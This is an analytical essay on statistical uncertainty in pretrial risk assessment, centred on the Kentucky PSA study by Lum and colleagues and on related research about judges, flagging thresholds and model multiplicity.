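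At the estimated tau, the intervals stayed fairly wide even with far more arrests than a person could realistically have. By an approximate calculation from the model, a typical interval would run from about 6% to 45% after five arrests and from about 11% to 32% after 50. The interval after 50 arrests includes the average rates of PSA groups two, three and four.

The preprint gives an average interval length below 0.10 after about 100 arrests, and about 0.06 after a single arrest if tau were 0.10. Both figures look too small. With a tau of 0.10, 95% of people like the simulated one would have probabilities between 0.15 and 0.26 before any outcome is known. That interval is 0.11 long, and one outcome barely changes it. For 100 arrests, the ordinary formula for a proportion of 0.20 gives an interval 0.16 long, and the information in the model's bell curve shortens it only to about 0.15. The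 length would fall below 0.10 after roughly 240 arrests. The abstract of the version that Lum and colleagues published in 2022 gives no interval lengths, so the discrepancy remains unexplained.

Correcting the lengths would not reverse the conclusion. At the estimated tau, longer intervals mean that even more arrests would be needed. With a tau of 0.10, an interval of 0.11 after one arrest is still only about a quarter as long as the interval at a tau of 0.45. The simulation therefore shows that a model with a separate term for each person does not always produce large uncertainty about individuals. If people with the same covariates had behaved more alike in Kentucky, the same model would have estimated a smaller tau and produced much narrower intervals.

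Narrow intervals alone would not separate people whose predictions are close together, so Lum and colleagues ran another simulation in which they varied the strength of the covariates. With weak covariates, people had median probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 or 0.25. With strong covariates, the medians were 0.01, 0.25 or 0.50. They ran each set with tau at 0.45 and at 0.10. Strong covariates and a tau of 0.10 produced groups whose intervals did not overlap. They judged Kentucky to be closer to the case with weak covariates and a tau of 0.45.

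Of the two conditions, a small tau seems to matter more. With strong covariates but a tau of 0.45, and no recorded outcomes, the interval runs from 6% to 58% for a median of 0.25 and from 19% to 81% for a median of 0.50. With weak covariates but a tau of 0.10, the three intervals hardly overlap, at 3% to 7%, 11% to 20% and 19% to 32%. The two conditions are linked in practice, because a useful new covariate, such as whether people have a way to get to court, would both spread the predictions further apart and shrink tau.

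## What the finding means for courts, and the objections to it

### The fairness standard and the recommendation

Most research on the fairness of risk assessment instruments compares racial groups, for example by measuring whether more black than white people wrongly receive a high-risk label. Lum and colleagues propose a standard based on uncertainty, under which courts should rarely or never treat two people differently because of a model's predictions if the model cannot statistically distinguish them.

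The Kentucky risk groups do badly by this standard. Lum and colleagues conclude that we could be confident about most people's groups only if the vast majority of people were put in the same one. Such a tool would give courts almost no basis for treating people differently.

Taken literally, though, the standard forbids too much. Suppose a court counts two people as distinguishable when it can be 95% certain which of them is more likely to miss court. By the Kentucky estimates, people with predictions of 0.08 and 0.36 are distinguishable, but a person at 0.18 is not distinguishable from either. If the court must treat the person at 0.18 like each of the other two, it must also treat those two alike, even though they are distinguishable. The word "rarely" allows some exceptions, but Lum and colleagues don't specify how many.

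Lum, Dunson and Johndrow's one policy recommendation is modest. They want officials considering a tool and judges deciding on release to know that confidence in any individual's risk group is usually low. How much weight to give this uncertainty is "largely a matter of policy and law, not statistics". They suggest that group averages may matter more to someone evaluating a policy, and individual uncertainty to someone deciding a case.

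Critics of the tools drew a stronger conclusion on the web page *New study shows that individual variety within risk lables make the labels*, where they call the labels "too weak to be meaningful" and the distinctions between risk levels "arbitrary". This is fair for the line between two neighbouring groups, but not for the difference between the lowest and highest groups, whose members missed court at rates of 8% and 36%.

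### Flagging people only with high certainty

Lum and colleagues also describe a way to build uncertainty into the tool. A court would choose a threshold, c, and a level of certainty, h. It would then flag a person only if the probability is at least h that the person's own probability of missing court exceeds c. In the paper's example, the court flags people for additional review when it can be 95% certain that their probability of missing court is above 0.25.

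An ordinary cut-off takes account only of the prediction. Someone with no recorded outcomes and a prediction of 0.36 would be well above a cut-off of 0.25. But with a tau of 0.45, there is only about a 73% chance that this person's own probability exceeds 0.25, so the court would not flag them. The model's formula gives the prediction that such a person would need:

| Threshold (c) | Prediction needed for 90% certainty | For 95% certainty | For 99% certainty |
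|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Few people in Kentucky have predicted probabilities of missing court this high. Even in the highest-risk group that Lum and colleagues formed from their own model, the average was 0.54. They found that a court that required 99% certainty could not describe anyone as more likely than not to miss court. If it required 90% certainty, it would flag almost nobody at any threshold above 0.4.

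The rule sets separate thresholds for flagging someone: how likely a missed court date must be, and how sure the court must be of that likelihood. Under this rule, the court would fail to flag many people who later miss court. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to people who are flagged. Requiring 95% certainty makes sense before detaining someone, but there is little reason to require it before sending a text-message reminder.

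### Whether the spread should change a decision

Lum and colleagues imagine a judge who might detain a group whose members all have a 35% chance of missing court, but release a group with the same average risk if a quarter of its members are below 20% and another quarter are above 50%. The judge accepts releasing the people above 50% to avoid a 25% chance of detaining someone whose own risk is below 20%.

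This hypothetical spread is somewhat wider than the one in Kentucky. With a tau of 0.45, in a group of people with identical covariates and an average probability of 35%, about 18% would have a probability below 20% and about 17% would have one above 50%.

Mossman had already argued, against Hart and colleagues, that a decision requires the best single estimate, not a narrow interval. In his example, two sisters bet on pennies drawn from jars, and a ticket pays $1 if the penny comes from the Denver mint. If a sister's best estimate is that 20% of a jar's pennies are from Denver, a fair price for the ticket is 20 cents, however unsure she is about the exact share. The pennies in a jar also differ as much as they could, since each one either comes from Denver or doesn't, but this doesn't change the price because she can't tell which penny will be drawn.

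The same reasoning applies to pretrial release if the court only adds up costs. Suppose a missed court date costs 1, detaining someone costs 0.4, and detention always prevents the missed date. Releasing someone from the 35% group then costs 0.35 on average, which is less than detention. If a quarter of the group have a probability of 0.15, half have 0.35 and a quarter have 0.55, the average cost of release is

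0.25 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.35

The court should still release them. If detention cost only 0.3, it should detain them, again regardless of the spread.

So the judge in Lum and colleagues' example must be considering something else. A judge who would detain a group whose members all have a 35% probability must put the harm of detention below 0.35, say at 0.3. On that basis alone, the same judge would detain the mixed group too. Releasing the mixed group makes sense if detaining a person whose own probability is low is a wrong in itself. If this wrong adds 0.3 to the harm for a quarter of the group, the average harm rises to 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.375, which is above 0.35, so release is better.

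But someone could equally object to releasing people whose own probability is high. If that also adds a loss of 0.3 for a quarter of the group, the average loss from release is 0.425, and detention is once again the better choice. The judge's reasoning therefore works only if a mistaken detention is worse than a mistaken release. Many people believe this about punishment, and it seems at least as plausible for defendants who have not yet been convicted.

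Dawid's view that a person's risk depends on the information used raises a harder problem. Someone who knew in advance which people would miss court would give 65% of the group a probability of zero, even if the Kentucky model gave all of them 0.35. If it is wrong to detain people with low individual probabilities, it is unclear why the Kentucky model's probabilities are the ones that count. One possible answer is that a fairer or more careful assessment could have discovered lasting differences between people, whereas nobody could have foreseen a car breaking down on the morning of a hearing. That answer depends on the differences being lasting, which the Kentucky study assumed but did not test.

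Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, offer a formal way to include such wrongs. They let the value of a decision depend on what would have happened under the alternatives, so a court can, for example, count the regret of detaining someone who would have caused no trouble if released. They also point out that a risk score predicts only what happens without intervention. Two people may be equally likely to be rearrested if released without bail, yet bail might prevent the arrest of one and make no difference to the other.

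This matters for missed court dates because detention is not the only way to prevent them. In Emanuel and Ho's experiment, text-message reminders cut missed hearings by 39%. If reminders worked as well for the group in this example, they would lower its average probability from 0.35 to about 0.21. That is below the 0.3 threshold above which detention is worthwhile, even before counting any wrong to people with low probabilities.

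The spread also matters when a court can learn more before it decides. In the group with probabilities of 0.15, 0.35 and 0.55, and a detention cost of 0.4, a court with no more information releases everyone, at an average cost of 0.35. If it could find out each person's probability, it would detain only the quarter at 0.55, and the average cost would fall to about 0.31, so the information would be worth almost 0.04 per person. If everyone had a probability of 0.35, the information would be worth nothing. A large tau is therefore a reason to look for better information, such as whether people can get to court. Waiting for more arrests would help little, because the intervals narrow slowly.

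### Judges with and without the tool

Judges who stop using a tool still have to decide whom to release, and they face the same uncertainty about individuals. In a 2022 paper summarised in Chicago Policy Review's *Risk Assessment Instruments as a Part of Bail Reform*, Desmarais, Monahan and Austin argue that the tools should be compared with unaided judges, not with perfection. They write that statistical predictions of behaviour have been more accurate than human ones in many fields. Judges also differ from one another. In New York City, the most lenient fifth released a share of defendants about 22 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth did, although the court assigned cases almost at random.

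A judge may learn things at a hearing that the records leave out, such as an illness or a new job, which could reduce the uncertainty. But judges don't always hold hearings. In the Utah counties that Imai and colleagues studied, judges made the first decision from files alone. They saw the charges, the police officer's sworn statement and any criminal history they looked up. In randomly selected cases, they also saw the PSA results.

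Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a similar trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. For each outcome separately, such as a missed court date or a new offence, they counted a decision as correct if the judge required cash bail from someone who would otherwise have had that outcome, or released without cash bail someone who would not have had it. Seeing the PSA's recommendation did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Following the recommendation every time would have led to more errors about missed court dates and new violent offences, largely because the PSA recommended cash bail for many people who didn't need it. This is evidence against assuming that a tool will outperform a judge. However, the trial did not test the risk scores alone, because the recommendation also depends on a local formula for turning scores into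 advice.

The PSA results also changed relatively few decisions. In Dane County, the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases without the PSA and 25% with it. In Utah, the figures were 58% and 52%, and most of these disagreements arose because judges required cash bail when the PSA recommended release without it.

Interviews with judges suggest why. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) spoke to 27 judges in four large urban courts and found that they used scores selectively. Some relied on the scores when they had no time to read a file. One admitted to citing a score to justify a release that a victim opposed. Another dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal history.

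One judge found scores most useful when they were very high or very low, and said of middling scores, "I don't know if that's super helpful". This fits the Kentucky finding that people in the middle groups are the least likely to have a probability within their group's range. Her own explanation was simply that she would have expected a middling score anyway.

These habits make it hard to predict what would happen if courts followed Lum and colleagues' recommendation. Several judges told Esthappan that they dreaded news reports about someone they had released, and they faced no similar scrutiny for detaining people unnecessarily. Under that pressure, a judge who learns that a low score is uncertain might treat the uncertainty as a reason to detain. The Utah and Wisconsin trials can't show how judges would respond, because they compared judges who saw the PSA results with judges who didn't,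 and did not vary the information about uncertainty in those results.

Courts show little sign of having adopted the recommendation. Imai and colleagues write that the PSA report contains the scores, the nine facts behind them, the relevant events in the person's criminal history and a recommendation. According to Chicago Policy Review, New York City redesigned its report in 2019 to show the person's likelihood of appearing in court and the data behind the score. Neither description mentions a measure of how far the individual might differ from the group.

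### Other kinds of uncertainty

Later researchers have proposed warnings and safeguards of their own, but for different kinds of uncertainty. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, considers how often a "high-risk" flag for violence is correct. The answer depends on how common violence is and on the flag's likelihood ratio, which is the share of people flagged among those who go on to be violent, divided by the share flagged among those who do not. For a flag to be right at least half the time,

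likelihood ratio ≥ (1 − base rate) ÷ base rate

If 3% of released people are arrested for a violent felony before their case ends, a tool's likelihood ratio must be at least 0.97 ÷ 0.03, or about 32, for at least half of its flags to be correct. Pollanen estimates that current tools achieve ratios between 2 and 6. With a ratio of 4, about 11% of flags would be correct, so a court would detain about nine people to prevent one violent offence.

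This difficulty arises because violence is rare, and it would remain even if everyone with a flag had the same probability. Missed court dates are much more common. At Kentucky's overall rate of 20.7%, the required ratio is 3.8. The PSA's top group, in which 36% missed court, has a ratio of about 2.2. The top group from Lum and colleagues' own model, in which half missed court, just reaches 3.8.

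Pollanen chooses the 50% threshold by analogy with the legal standard "more likely than not", and does not claim that the law requires it for detention. Simply comparing harms could give a much lower threshold. If a violent offence were ten times as bad as a detention, an 11% chance of an offence would justify detaining someone, though many people would reject that way of deciding.

Pollanen also proposes printing a warning on risk reports that the flag "does NOT mean the defendant will be violent" and is correct about one time in nine. This would correct a common misreading, but it describes only the group rate. A judge would still not learn how much flagged people differ from one another, which is what Lum and colleagues want to convey.

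Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, study whether a person's result depends on which of several equally good models a prison service chooses. Like Pollanen, they do not cite the Kentucky study. They assembled records of 17,542 releases from prisons in Catalonia and used about 12,000 of them to build and test simple scoring models that predict whether someone will return to prison for a new crime. In a pool of 78 models with similar accuracy, two chosen at random gave the same person the same prediction 91% of the time. All 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of people.

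Models with similar error rates could agree less often than this. If each model in a large pool is wrong about 35% of people, roughly the error rate of the simple models in this study, two of them might agree only 54% of the time in the worst case. In Catalonia, the models mostly made mistakes about the same people.

This is consistent with the Kentucky finding, because models can give similar predictions for a person without capturing how that person differs from others with the same record. If 78 models used the same covariates, they could all predict 0.22 for a group of people whose own probabilities ranged from 0.04 to 0.52.

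When models disagree about a person, Singh and Castillo suggest using the lowest risk score. Like certainty-based flagging, this gives the individual the benefit of the doubt. Compared with a single simple model, it reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly classified as reoffenders from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%.

Models' risk estimates for the same person differ more when their developers make more varied choices. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025), Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is cancerous, and applied them all to the same 100 patients. They varied the statistical method, the way of measuring tumours and the hospital that supplied the data, as well as the sample of patients used for training.

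When only the sample varied, the middle 95% of a patient's estimates spanned an average of 0.22 with 400 patients per sample and 0.04 with 10,000. When everything varied, the average range was 0.39 even with 10,000 patients, and one patient's range was 0.99. On average, the models were still very good at ranking patients by risk. The Catalan models may have agreed so well partly because they all came from the same prison system's data and used the same recorded facts.

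Despite these results, Barreñada and colleagues argue that such models are worth using if they improve outcomes for patients overall, even when individual estimates are unreliable. This resembles Mossman's argument about betting. But they also want doctors to discuss the uncertainty with patients and decide on treatment together. Unlike a patient offered surgery, a defendant cannot refuse detention, and most of the benefit goes to other people, so good average results are a weaker justification in court than in a hospital.
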